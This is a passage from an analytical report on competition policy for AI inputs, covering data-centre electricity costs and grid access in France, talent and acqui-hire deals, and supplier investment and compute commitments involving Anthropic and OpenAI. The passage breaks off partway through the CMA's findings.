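A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 TWh. Paying €20 less per megawatt-hour than a competitor saves its owner about €175 million a year.

This is a small sum next to the cost of the equipment. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre cost $50–60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. Two forecasts allow a rough check of the total. Morales reported that the IEA expected $4 trillion of spending by 2030. EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026) reports that the property company JLL expects capacity to grow from 103 to 200 GW. Dividing the spending by the 97 GW of added capacity gives about $41 billion per gigawatt, which is of the same order of magnitude, although the forecasts may not cover the same years or kinds of spending.

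If the chips and related equipment cost €35 billion (treating a dollar as a euro) and become obsolete after five years, they lose €7 billion in value each year, 40 times the annual saving from cheaper power. If the equipment is ready but the grid connection is a year late, the owner would therefore lose as much as cheaper power would save in 40 years.

A careful developer would not order the chips until it was sure of the grid connection. If it has spent only €10 billion, on land, buildings and cooling, and could have earned 8% elsewhere, a year's delay costs it €800 million. That is still more than it would save from four years of cheaper power. Neither figure includes the customers it loses to competitors that opened on time.

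This helps to explain why some American developers generate their own power from gas. If on-site generation costs €40 more per megawatt-hour than the grid, the extra cost for a one-gigawatt site is €350 million a year, which is less than the cost of waiting. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* cites an IEA estimate that data centres will have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity by 2030. But developers have to wait for turbines too. Orders for turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers and grid connections among the bottlenecks.

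The price of electricity matters more to companies that rent out data-centre space to customers who bring their own servers. A French industry study put electricity at 30–50% of a data centre's operating costs, which exclude the purchase of chips, so the figure is compatible with the example. A company that pays €20 more per megawatt-hour than its competitors could lose customers to them, though the same difference would hardly affect the cost of training a model.

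### The Autorité's study of energy and AI

The Autorité de la concurrence published the fullest treatment of these questions by a G7 competition authority on 17 December 2025. The 33-page study, *Les questions concurrentielles relatives à l’impact énergétique et environnemental de l’Intelligence Artificielle*, followed up the Autorité's 2024 opinion on generative AI. A legal briefing, Mondaq's *French Competition Authority's new thinking*, called the study a first among the big European competition regulators.

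The study covers the energy and environmental effects of generative AI, mainly those of data centres. It excludes the energy that AI may save in other industries, so it does not assess whether AI's net effect is good or bad. The Autorité consulted RTE (France's high-voltage grid operator), the environment ministry and companies, and otherwise relied mostly on published reports. It described the available data as patchy, hard to compare and sometimes contradictory. AI's share of data-centre electricity is also uncertain. The IEA estimates it from the consumption of specialised AI servers, which is 24% of the total, but some AI work runs on ordinary servers, and AI servers also handle other tasks.

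French data centres used about 10 TWh a year in the early 2020s. RTE expects 12–20 TWh in 2030 and 19–28 TWh in 2035, around 4% of national consumption. France has plenty of low-carbon electricity, but a grid connection takes five to seven years on average, and the authorities see a risk that the grid around Paris and Marseille will run out of capacity.

The Autorité identified three ways in which these energy issues could affect competition, the most direct being access to energy. Scarce connections and uncertain prices can keep small companies out of the market or stop them from growing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which together have an estimated 58% of the world's capacity in very large data centres, can negotiate better terms with energy suppliers. Some companies also told the Autorité they feared that the largest companies would reserve more power than they needed. The Autorité considered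 these risks hypothetical in France for now.

Saving energy could also help smaller companies, through what the study calls frugality. The customer first asks whether a task needs AI at all, and the service then uses as few resources as the task allows. According to the consultancy Carbone 4, the smallest model from the French developer Mistral has about a hundredth of the environmental impact of its largest and still handles simple requests well. A small developer could therefore compete on price or win customers who care about their footprint. But large companies can save energy too. Google said it had cut the energy used by a typical Gemini text request by a factor of 33 in twelve months.

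Frugality will attract customers only if they can believe what companies say about it. The Autorité warned that companies could, in some circumstances, break competition law by making misleading environmental claims. It said that competitors could also break the law by jointly deciding to withhold information that customers want, as could a dominant company that decided to do so alone. Large companies might also buy stakes in developers of frugal AI to weaken competition from them.

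Several organisations are writing standards for measuring AI's environmental footprint. A common method would let customers compare services. It could also harm competition if the largest companies shaped it to suit their own products, if it required data that only they had, or if competitors used standard-setting meetings to exchange sensitive commercial information.

In its study, the Autorité de la concurrence asked for reliable and transparent data on AI's footprint. It also asked that access to suitable sites and to energy, particularly nuclear power, not be reserved in practice for the largest companies. It encouraged everyone concerned to check whether the government's connection reforms help data centres to compete, and to propose further measures if necessary. It invited companies to report suspicious conduct, or to ask its general rapporteur for informal guidance on environmental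 projects. The study does not name any company as having broken the law. The Autorité called it its first study on the topic in the press release *The Autorité publishes its study on the competition issues* (2025).

### Do long-term power contracts shut others out?

A long-term contract gives the buyer a predictable price and the generator a reliable income. Both have become more valuable in 2026, and companies that fixed their electricity price before gas prices rose were prudent to do so. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* reports that disruption in the Strait of Hormuz drove gas prices in Europe and Asia to their highest levels since the crisis of 2022–23.

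The effect on other buyers depends largely on whether the contract adds to supply. The following examples all appear in the French study.

| Buyer and seller | Size | Where the power comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and Brookfield, 2024 | 10.5 GW | New renewable capacity in the US and Europe |
| Microsoft and Constellation, 2024 | About 850 MW | Restart of a closed American reactor |
| Equinix and wpd, 2024 | 300 GWh a year | Seven new French wind farms |
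| Meta and Constellation, 2025 | 20 years | An existing American nuclear plant |
| Data4 and EDF, 2025 | 40 MW for 12 years | EDF's existing French reactors |

Microsoft's contract with Brookfield was eight times larger than any previous corporate power purchase, but the power comes from projects that might not have gone ahead without a buyer. The contract therefore seems unlikely to deprive rivals of electricity directly, though it could do so indirectly if the new wind and solar farms took grid connections or equipment that other projects needed.

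Meta's contract is more ambiguous because the plant was already supplying the grid. Constellation said the deal would replace a state subsidy due to expire in 2027. If the plant would otherwise have closed, Meta preserved supply that benefits everyone, but if it would have stayed open, Meta secured power that other buyers could have had. An authority would need the plant's accounts to determine whether it would have closed.

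The contract between EDF, France's dominant electricity producer, and the data-centre company Data4 is too small to shut out other buyers. Data4 expects about 230 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, less than 0.1% of what EDF's French reactors produce. The contract covers 40 megawatts of reactor capacity, which would yield 350 GWh a year if the reactors always ran at full power. The expected volume is about two-thirds of that, and Data4 shares the costs and risks of actual production. Contracts for one-gigawatt sites would be a greater concern, because each site would use more than 2% of the reactors' output and ten would use about a quarter.

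EDF began to offer these contracts as France ended a scheme that had let competing suppliers buy some of EDF's nuclear power at a regulated price. The scheme expired on 31 December 2025. The Autorité and the CRE, the French energy regulator, have warned that EDF must not use the new contracts to discriminate, refuse supply or tie up large industrial customers at the expense of its competitors. EDF does not sell AI models, so it has a more obvious reason to exclude rival electricity suppliers than AI developers.

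Small developers may still lose out even if no one intends to restrict competition. A generator signing a twelve-year contract wants a customer that will last that long, which favours Meta over a start-up. Companies such as Data4 and Equinix can partly solve this problem because they buy power on long contracts and rent space to many customers. An authority that treated every long contract as a threat could therefore hurt the small developers it wanted to protect.

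### When is it hoarding to reserve a connection?

A company could more plausibly foreclose rivals by reserving grid capacity than by signing a power contract, because competitors cannot simply build another grid. But a large gap between reserved and used capacity does not prove hoarding. Suppose a company plans a site that will need 100 MW in its first year and 500 MW in its fifth. It has to reserve all 500 MW at the start because it cannot count on getting the rest later. In the first year, 400 MW would go unused, as they would if the company only wanted to keep rivals out.

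An authority could ask whether the reservation would make commercial sense if it had no effect on competitors. Signed customers, equipment orders and internal forecasts that match the reservation would suggest that it would. It would be more suspicious if the company had reserved capacity in several places where its rivals wanted to expand, had no realistic plan to use it, and refused to give any of it back. The amount also has to be significant locally. An idle 400 MW matters much more where only 500 MW remain than where 5 GW are available.

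The French study lists abandoned projects, delays and gradual growth as ordinary reasons for unused capacity, and also mentions possible predatory strategies by some companies. It does not estimate how much each contributes. The fear of hoarding is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown publicly that hoarding has kept an AI developer out of the French market.

### Competition authorities, energy regulators or grid planners?

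Grid rules can deal with most hoarding of capacity faster than a competition case. Since 2023, anyone who wants to reserve capacity in France has had to prove control of the land. Network operators can also reduce a customer's contracted power if the customer uses less than that amount, under conditions set by the CRE, and can recover capacity from a project that falls behind its declared plan. RTE has been discussing a further change that would give capacity to the projects that are finished first instead of those that applied first. None of these rules requires proof that a company is dominant or that its conduct harms competition, as an abuse case would. Such cases can take years, as the French inquiry into Nvidia has.

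But grid rules can favour large companies. In 2025 the French government created a fast track that cuts the wait to three or four years for sites of 400 MW to 1 GW. At the government's request, RTE reserved 3.1 GW at four such sites for nine months. A developer that needs 50 MW does not qualify, and could benefit only by renting space from a company that does. A rule that rewards the first finished project may also favour whoever has the most money to build quickly. Competition authorities are well placed to point out such effects before governments adopt the rules, which may be the most useful thing they can do about energy.

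Energy regulators have better tools than competition authorities for dealing with contracts that shift costs onto other customers. In November 2024 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected an arrangement that would have let an Amazon data centre take more power directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two utilities had argued that other customers could pay up to $140 million a year more for the grid as a result. They described a harm to electricity customers in general, which would not have fitted easily into a case about competition in AI.

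Competition law is still necessary if a dominant electricity supplier treats similar data centres differently, or if a technology company buys a business that already has scarce connections. In December 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to pay $4.75 billion for Intersect, which develops power plants and data-centre sites. An authority reviewing this kind of deal can ask whether the target would otherwise have offered its sites to the buyer's rivals. According to the French study, technology companies may also become sellers of electricity, since they own backup generators and batteries and can offer to cut their consumption for a fee.

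Governments will make many of the important decisions, because they control planning and public investment. Energy was a key sticking point with the United States at the G7 digital ministers' talks in May 2026, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact*. The final declaration covered energy consumption, including the pressure on grids, but not the wider environmental impact that France had wanted to include. Kitson (2026) reported the IEA's forecast for one part of that impact in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

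Anne Le Henanff, France's digital minister, said she had aimed to get the United States to accept that the subject needed discussion, which it had not done when the talks began. She thought expecting precise commitments from Washington would be "highly ambitious". The agreed wording gives the competition authorities a reason to look at energy as an input, but sets no common position on who should get a grid connection first.

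## Researchers and engineers

Talent, as an AI input, means the people who know how to build and run advanced models. Some devise training methods, and others keep thousands of chips working together. Unlike the chips a company owns or the grid connection it reserves, these people can resign and take years of experience to a competitor. They may also turn down the highest-paying offer because another company has more computing power or better colleagues.

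Talent is harder for one company to lock up than other inputs because people can change jobs. If a company hires ten of a rival's best engineers, the rival can try to win them back. Departing staff are not allowed to take confidential documents or use trade secrets, but they keep their general skills, so methods spread as people move. The scarcest skill is probably experience of very large training runs, which people can get only where there are enough chips, so a shortage of computing power contributes to the shortage of talent.

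### The market for AI researchers

Public evidence on where the leading researchers work is incomplete. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated from papers at a major conference that 57% of the top 2% of AI researchers worked in the United States in 2022. That figure is old and broken down by country, but a competition authority would need to know how many work for each employer.

The teams involved can be very small. Eiso Kant, chief executive of the start-up Poolside, said that fewer than 70 people had built its model, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*. Fewer than 115 worked on it in engineering and research in all. A company of that size could lose its ability to compete if a few dozen people left.

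*The New York Times* reported in 2025 that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. Few people get such offers, but *The Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's stock awards that year at an average of about $1.5 million per employee.

Paying these sums can make commercial sense for a company with a lot of computing power. If a researcher finds a way to train models 1% more cheaply, a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing saves $100 million, while a start-up that spends $100 million saves $1 million. The start-up cannot match the larger company's offer, even though nobody is trying to exclude it. An authority that wants start-ups to attract better researchers may therefore achieve more by improving start-ups' access to chips than by objecting to high pay.

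Researchers also move often. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its new staff for at least two years, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Some leave to found companies. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025 and raised about $2 billion within months. In January 2026 two of her co-founders returned to OpenAI. This suggests a competitive labour market, although the biggest offers come from a handful of companies.

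### Hiring, no-hire agreements and non-competes

Hiring a competitor's engineer for more money is usually normal competition. The engineer earns more, and the competitor has to offer better pay or more interesting work to keep its other engineers. Merger control does not apply to one person changing jobs. A dominant company could in theory hire people mainly to keep them from its rivals, a practice that Cornerstone Research, an economics consultancy, lists as "talent hoarding". This would be expensive, because the company would have to keep paying people it did not need, and bored researchers can leave. A competition authority would want to know whether the people hired were doing useful work.

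In a no-hire agreement, employers promise not to compete for each other's staff. Suppose an engineer earns €200,000 and a rival company would pay her €300,000. Under a no-hire agreement between the two companies, she never gets the offer, and the rival does without her skills. Authorities generally treat such agreements as cartels unless the restriction is a limited and necessary part of a legitimate deal.

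Both the EU and France punished such agreements in June 2025. The European Commission fined the food-delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million in its first decision on a labour-market cartel, although the case also covered market sharing and exchanges of sensitive information. Delivery Hero owned a minority stake in Glovo during the cartel, and AI companies that invest in one another could be tempted to make similar agreements. In France, the Autorité fined engineering and IT-services companies €29.5 million for unwritten no-hire agreements. It did not find that narrower clauses in particular partnership contracts broke the law.

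In a case closer to AI, the Commission also inspected companies that build data centres in November 2024 because it suspected no-hire agreements. In the United States, Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe agreed in 2015 to pay $415 million to settle engineers' claims over earlier agreements of this kind. American guidelines of January 2025 warn that companies and individuals can face criminal charges for such agreements.

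In a non-compete clause, an employee promises their employer not to join a competitor for some time after leaving. The clause can protect trade secrets, but it can also keep people from joining the companies that would use their skills best. French courts enforce it only if it protects a legitimate interest, has limits in time and place, and gives the employee financial compensation. EU competition law rarely applies to these clauses because it covers agreements between businesses, and an employee is not a separate business.

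In 2024 the FTC adopted a rule against almost all non-competes, but a Texas court set it aside before it took effect. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025 and began bringing cases against individual employers instead. California courts refuse to enforce most non-competes, so a researcher in San Francisco can usually join a competitor immediately. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some staff in London to non-competes of up to a year, on full pay. After a year away, a researcher's knowledge may be out of date.

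An acqui-hire falls between ordinary hiring and a merger. The buyer hires a group of key staff and, unlike in an ordinary hire, usually also pays the company they leave, often for a licence to its technology. Free movement of staff makes such deals easier, because a buyer doesn't need to own a company to employ its people. Law360's *FTC Focus* (2026) describes the FTC's interest in acqui-hires as part of its wider concern with how companies' conduct affects workers.

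### Microsoft and Inflection

Microsoft's deal with Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, was the first large AI acqui-hire to get a full written decision. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan and most of its 70 staff, according to ITPro's *Microsoft swerves anti-trust probe over Inflection AI ‘arrangements’*. Microsoft also paid Inflection for a non-exclusive licence and a promise not to sue over the hiring.

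Microsoft argued that hiring Inflection's employees was not a merger because each had resigned and accepted an individual offer, Microsoft had set no minimum number of acceptances, and Inflection still owned Pi and its technology. The CMA rejected this argument in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), based on what Microsoft gained in practice. British merger law covers the acquisition of an "enterprise", which can be part of a business's activities, so the CMA asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring people and buying assets separately.

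The CMA decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's core team, together with the licence from Inflection, amounted to a merger. The former Inflection staff arrived as a team with shared know-how, established projects and ways of working, and could continue part of Inflection's work at once. The job offers were conditional on Inflection's promise not to sue, which made the hires look less like separate decisions. The CMA thought that hiring the core team would have been enough for a merger even without the licence.

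Inflection's UK turnover was too low for a review, so the CMA relied on the companies' combined share of UK web visits to chatbots. This was 60–70%, of which Inflection contributed at most 5 percentage points. The CMA counted ChatGPT in Microsoft's share because it thought Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. If it had counted only Copilot for Microsoft, the combined share might not have reached the 25% needed for a review.

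The CMA cleared the deal in September 2024. Pi had few users and had failed to build a lasting audience. Competitors could copy its more emotionally sensitive style if users came to value it. Business customers did not find Inflection's models more attractive than established alternatives. The CMA examined competition in chatbots and models, but did not separately assess whether Microsoft had gained power over researchers as an employer.

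The European Commission also thought the deal was a merger. In a statement republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), it said the assets were enough to transfer Inflection's position in models and chatbots to Microsoft. Seven EU countries had asked the Commission to review the deal, which was too small to need notification. They withdrew their requests after the Court of Justice ruled that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. The ACM, the Dutch competition authority, had been concerned that Microsoft was eliminating an innovative new entrant, but it had no power to review the deal.

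Germany reached a third outcome, in which the Inflection deal counted as a takeover but the competition authority could not review it. The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) calls the deal a de facto takeover. The price was above the €400 million threshold for a German review, but Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users for the company to have substantial operations there, which a review also requires. Before this case, the authority had not thought it could use merger control against direct hiring, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2025).

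The three authorities therefore agreed that an acqui-hire can be a merger. They differed over whether they could review the Inflection deal, and only the CMA investigated its effects. Inflection survived under a new chief executive and concentrated on business customers. In August 2024 it announced limits on free use of Pi. It had largely left the consumer chatbot market, but the CMA's evidence suggests that it had been a weak competitor there.

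### The larger deals of 2025 and 2026

The later deals involved far more money and, in the case of Groq, a more important competitor.

| Deal | Main terms | What was left | Known review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion; licence, founders and some research staff | The product, customers and most staff | None |
| Nvidia and Enfabrica, September 2025 | About $900 million; licence and staff, including the chief executive | A company that continued to operate | None |
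| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion; licence, founder and other staff | An independent company with new leadership | US Justice Department inquiry |
| Nvidia and Poolside, August 2026 | $6 billion licence, 109 job offers, $1 billion stake | The three founders and a company without a published plan | None |

Windsurf made a tool that helps programmers write code. After OpenAI's planned purchase of the company for about $3 billion fell through, Google hired Windsurf's founders and researchers. Within days, another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf and kept the product going. In November 2025 Google released a competing tool, Antigravity, built by the team it had hired. Three US senators cited the hiring as an example of consolidation by large technology companies (Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, 2026). Windsurf was no longer independent, but programmers did not obviously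 have fewer tools to choose from.

The Groq deal is harder to dismiss because Groq designed chips for running AI models, where competition with Nvidia is stronger than in training. The deal's reported price was $20 billion, but Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists $13 billion at closing and another $4 billion within a year. Nvidia valued Groq's existing technology at $2.5 billion and recorded a further $14.4 billion as goodwill, mainly for the workforce and future development of the technology.

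About 85% of the value Nvidia recorded for the deal was therefore goodwill. Companies record goodwill when they acquire a business, so Nvidia's accountants evidently thought it had bought more than a licence and some employees. This fits the CMA's reasoning about Inflection, though accounting rules and merger law use different tests. Nvidia can reply that it bought no shares, customer contracts or existing products.

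Groq still exists. Simon Edwards became its chief executive, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. But investors valued it at $3.5 billion in August 2026, about half its value before its deal with Nvidia. In a letter to Nvidia, Warren and Blumenthal (2026) argued that a non-exclusive licence would be worth less to other companies now that the people who could improve the technology worked for Nvidia. They also cited a report that OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips but that talks ended after Nvidia's deal. OpenAI later agreed to buy capacity from Nvidia for running models.

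The lost talks are better evidence of harm than Groq's lower valuation because they suggest that a major customer, OpenAI, had seen Groq as an alternative, though they do not prove that OpenAI would have placed a large order. Customers could gain from the deal if Nvidia can produce Groq's technology on a scale that Groq could not. Nvidia announced a processor based on that technology in March 2026.

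The US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal to avoid review. It opened the inquiry soon after the deal was announced in December and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. US rules require companies to disregard any arrangement meant to avoid notification and to look at the substance of the deal. Nvidia says the deal promotes innovation and benefits consumers, but this does not explain why it was structured as it was.

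A fine for failing to notify would probably not deter a company of Nvidia's size. The maximum in 2025 was about $53,000 a day, or $19 million for a full year, around 0.1% of what Nvidia paid.

Poolside told its investors in a letter that its deal with Nvidia was neither an acquisition nor an acqui-hire, according to The Next Web. The founders stayed, but the 109 job offers nearly equal the number of people who had worked on the model. Poolside said it stopped building leading models because it lacked computing power. It had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips, missed the deadline and lost the cluster. If this account is complete, Poolside had stopped competing to build leading models before Nvidia took its staff. An authority would have to check the account against internal documents, because Poolside wrote it to explain the deal to the investors who would share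 the $6 billion.

### Rewarding founders or avoiding merger control?

Supporters say acqui-hires give founders and investors a way out when a start-up cannot continue alone. Truth on the Market's *Acquihires and Antitrust* adds that they help people change jobs and protect founders' reputations. It argues that most acqui-hires are harmless under American law because the competitive effects of moving talent are too fleeting or speculative.

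The point about founders and investors has some merit, because the prospect of an exit can persuade investors to finance a start-up. Suppose a start-up needs $100 million and has a 10% chance of becoming worth $800 million. Investors can expect only $80 million back, so they refuse. If there is also a 30% chance that the start-up will fail but a large company will pay $100 million for its team, the expected return rises to $110 million.

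That is a good argument against banning acqui-hires, but a weaker one against reviewing them. If an authority blocked one in ten of those deals, the expected return would still be $107 million. Slow or unpredictable reviews could do more damage, because a failing start-up may run out of money while it waits. The rewards can also be uneven. Many Windsurf employees whom Google did not hire expected to receive little or nothing until Cognition offered them a share in its purchase of the company.

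The claim that talent transfers are temporary is less convincing when a whole team moves. Researchers can leave their new employer, but large pay packages spread over several years encourage them to stay. The original start-up may not survive long enough to hire them back.

Competition law can still apply to acqui-hires, so critics can overstate their case too. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, said the agency could examine such deals even when companies had not reported them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said the agency was beginning to look very closely at acqui-hires and might issue guidance, the law firm Mintz (2026) reported.

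The companies can avoid a review before the deal takes effect. Timing matters more here than in most mergers because an authority can order a company to sell a factory but cannot order engineers to return to their old employer. It could require the buyer to release them from non-competes or bar the buyer from hiring more of the start-up's staff, but neither measure would necessarily rebuild the team. The case for advance review is therefore strong for deals that take most of a competitor's technical staff.

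Such a review should also consider competition between employers. Cornerstone Research says one possible harm of acqui-hires is that companies could use them to consolidate AI talent and hold down pay. A start-up's researchers might gain from the deal itself but have one fewer potential employer when they next want a raise. At present pay levels, this does not seem an urgent problem for leading researchers. It could matter more for engineers with narrower skills, such as chip designers, if Nvidia continues to hire teams from the few companies that compete to employ them.

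## Investments and supply contracts between AI developers and their suppliers

A large technology company can gain influence over an AI developer by investing in it and supplying it in the same deal, without buying it or hiring its staff. Typically, a cloud provider or chipmaker buys shares, and the developer commits to spend a much larger sum on the investor's products. A cloud provider may also sell the developer's models to its own customers. The developer gets money, chips, data centres that already have a grid connection and often a sales channel. Finding each of these separately might take years.

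### How Amazon's deal with Anthropic works

Anthropic had to disclose many of its contracts before it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026, so its dealings with Amazon are unusually well documented. Amazon first invested in 2023. The current agreement dates from April 2026, and Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, describes most of its terms. Money moves in both directions:

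1. Amazon paid about $5 billion for non-voting shares.
2. Anthropic committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. If it spends less, it has to pay the difference.
3. As Amazon's capacity reaches agreed milestones, Anthropic can draw up to $15 billion more from Amazon, $5 billion at a time, in return for shares.
4. Anthropic sells its Claude models through Amazon's cloud and pays Amazon a fee on those sales.
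5. Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans. It can convert them into shares within limits, or take repayment at maturity. It may then deduct what Anthropic owes from its own bills to Anthropic.

Anthropic can end the agreement only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported slightly different figures: more than $100 billion of spending, up to 5 gigawatts of capacity and up to $25 billion of investment.

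Even if Anthropic draws all the financing, Amazon would provide about $20 billion in new money, or 18% of the minimum Anthropic has to spend. Anthropic has to get the other $90 billion from customers and other investors, so most of what it pays Amazon would not be Amazon's own money.

Amazon's older loans to Anthropic have become worth more than the whole supply contract. They convert into shares at about $3.37 each, and Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that the loans were worth about $152.8 billion at that price. A 12% ownership cap prevents Amazon from converting most of them for now. Amazon still held 14.6% of the outstanding shares after the listing, so the cap presumably uses a broader count of shares. Without the cap, Amazon would hold 23.6%.

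### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, which uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Only part of the Amazon deal works this way. A loan to Anthropic from Broadcom, which helps to design Google's TPU chips, fits the definition more closely. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Anthropic can borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom but can use it only to pay the rent Broadcom charges for chips. Cape Fear Advisors put that rent at about $125.2 billion over five years, so the loan could cover about a third of it. Interest is normally 9% a year, and Anthropic adds it to the debt each quarter instead of paying in cash. If it borrowed $1 billion and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion.

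Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers, as carmakers do. This can harm competition when a rival has the better product but cannot offer a loan. Suppose Broadcom's chips cost 100 and a competitor's cost 95, and the developer has to borrow the whole price for a year. Broadcom lends at 9%, but banks charge 15% because they consider the developer risky. The developer would pay 109 for Broadcom's chips and 109.25 for the competitor's, so the loan outweighs the competitor's 5% price advantage. If the banks also lent at 9%, the competitor's chips would cost only 103.55. Circular financing is therefore most likely to distort the choice of supplier when the developer has few other sources of money.

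In the best-known plan of this kind, announced in September 2025, Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. The plan was a non-binding letter of intent. A month later, AMD instead offered OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as OpenAI installed AMD's chips and AMD's share price met certain targets. The offer resembles a discount on the chips, but AMD's existing shareholders pay for it because new shares dilute their stakes.

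Several competing suppliers now own part of Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) announced that AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a TSMC subsidiary bought about $26.0 billion of its non-voting shares when it listed. Google and Nvidia each paid $10 billion of this. Anthropic raised another $91.6 billion from its public offering, so these suppliers provided about 22% of the new money. Most of the money came from investors that do not sell chips or cloud services.

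### What the $895 billion covers

In a filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Less than a third of that is due to the cloud companies that invested in Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Google is due at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion.

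Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion is subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). For example, Anthropic could pay up to $120.5 billion under its agreements with SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of SpaceX, but from early 2027 either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic also expects to spend $125–150 billion on computing power from Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031, which it left out of its table of commitments.

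Anthropic has since raised the total slightly, to $900.9 billion on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half is due after 2030. The $70.7 billion due in the year from 30 September slightly exceeds what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate of $17.0 billion a quarter. Anthropic can afford this for now, since it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing. To make the later payments, it will need further growth or more money from investors.

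OpenAI has made commitments on a similar scale to Anthropic's. Writing in *AI* in September, Parekh (2026) compared about $750 billion in commitments for OpenAI with $517 billion for Anthropic, though outside estimates like these may differ in what they include.

The suppliers have in turn come to depend on OpenAI and Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the two companies accounted for roughly half of the $2 trillion in future orders at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to a report cited by The Decoder. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI alone brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September, about 11% of its revenue. A cloud provider would hesitate to cut off such a customer, but it would have much less to lose from mistreating a small start-up.

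### How much influence does a supplier get?

Lawyers distinguish several kinds of arrangement, although one deal can combine them.

| Arrangement | Influence over the developer | What an authority asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merger | Full control | Will the deal substantially reduce competition? |
| Minority stake | Depends on votes, board seats and vetoes | Is the influence strong enough for merger control to apply? If so, will competition suffer? |
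| Exclusive supply contract | No formal say, but the developer cannot use other suppliers | How much of the market does the contract close to competitors, and for how long? |
| Non-exclusive partnership | Usually little, unless the developer depends on its partner in practice | Do minimum purchases, shared information or other terms restrict competition? |

Authorities apply different thresholds to minority stakes. British merger control can apply once an investor has "material influence", meaning that it can influence the company's commercial policy. De facto control and legal control are higher levels in the British system. EU merger control generally requires "decisive influence", so it does not cover many minority stakes. American law can apply to a purchase of any number of shares if it may substantially lessen competition, with an exception for purely passive investments.

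Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic's shares but have almost no votes. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners mainly hold shares that carry votes only where the law requires it. A company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can appoint most of the directors.

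A supplier without voting rights in a developer may still influence it through contracts. A developer that gets nearly all its computing power from one company may hesitate to launch a product that company would dislike. The law firm Weil pointed out that the CMA had mostly applied the material influence test to shareholdings, and that the AI partnerships gave it a chance to consider influence through contracts.

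### What the American and British authorities found

The FTC's staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using a legal power to demand information from companies. When it published the staff report in January 2025, the FTC said that the partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment and that each cloud provider also developed its own AI. The cloud providers received shares of revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted and exclusive rights. They required the developers to spend much of the investment on the providers' cloud services.

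According to MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025), FTC staff identified three possible harms. The partnerships could affect access to computing resources and engineering talent, make it harder for a developer to change supplier, and give the cloud provider sensitive information that its competitors could not get.

The FTC staff report is good evidence of what the contracts contained, because the companies had to answer, but weaker evidence of harm, because the staff described what might happen and did not find that anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, dissented from part of the report in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs expected the new administration to examine the AI sector more closely, while Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025)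 called the report's significance uncertain. The FTC is not known to have brought a case over any of the three partnerships.

In Britain the CMA examined the same three partnerships, as well as Microsoft's investment in the French developer Mistral, and found that it could not review any of them as mergers. Its reasons differed:

- Microsoft and Mistral, May 2024: Microsoft had not gained material influence.
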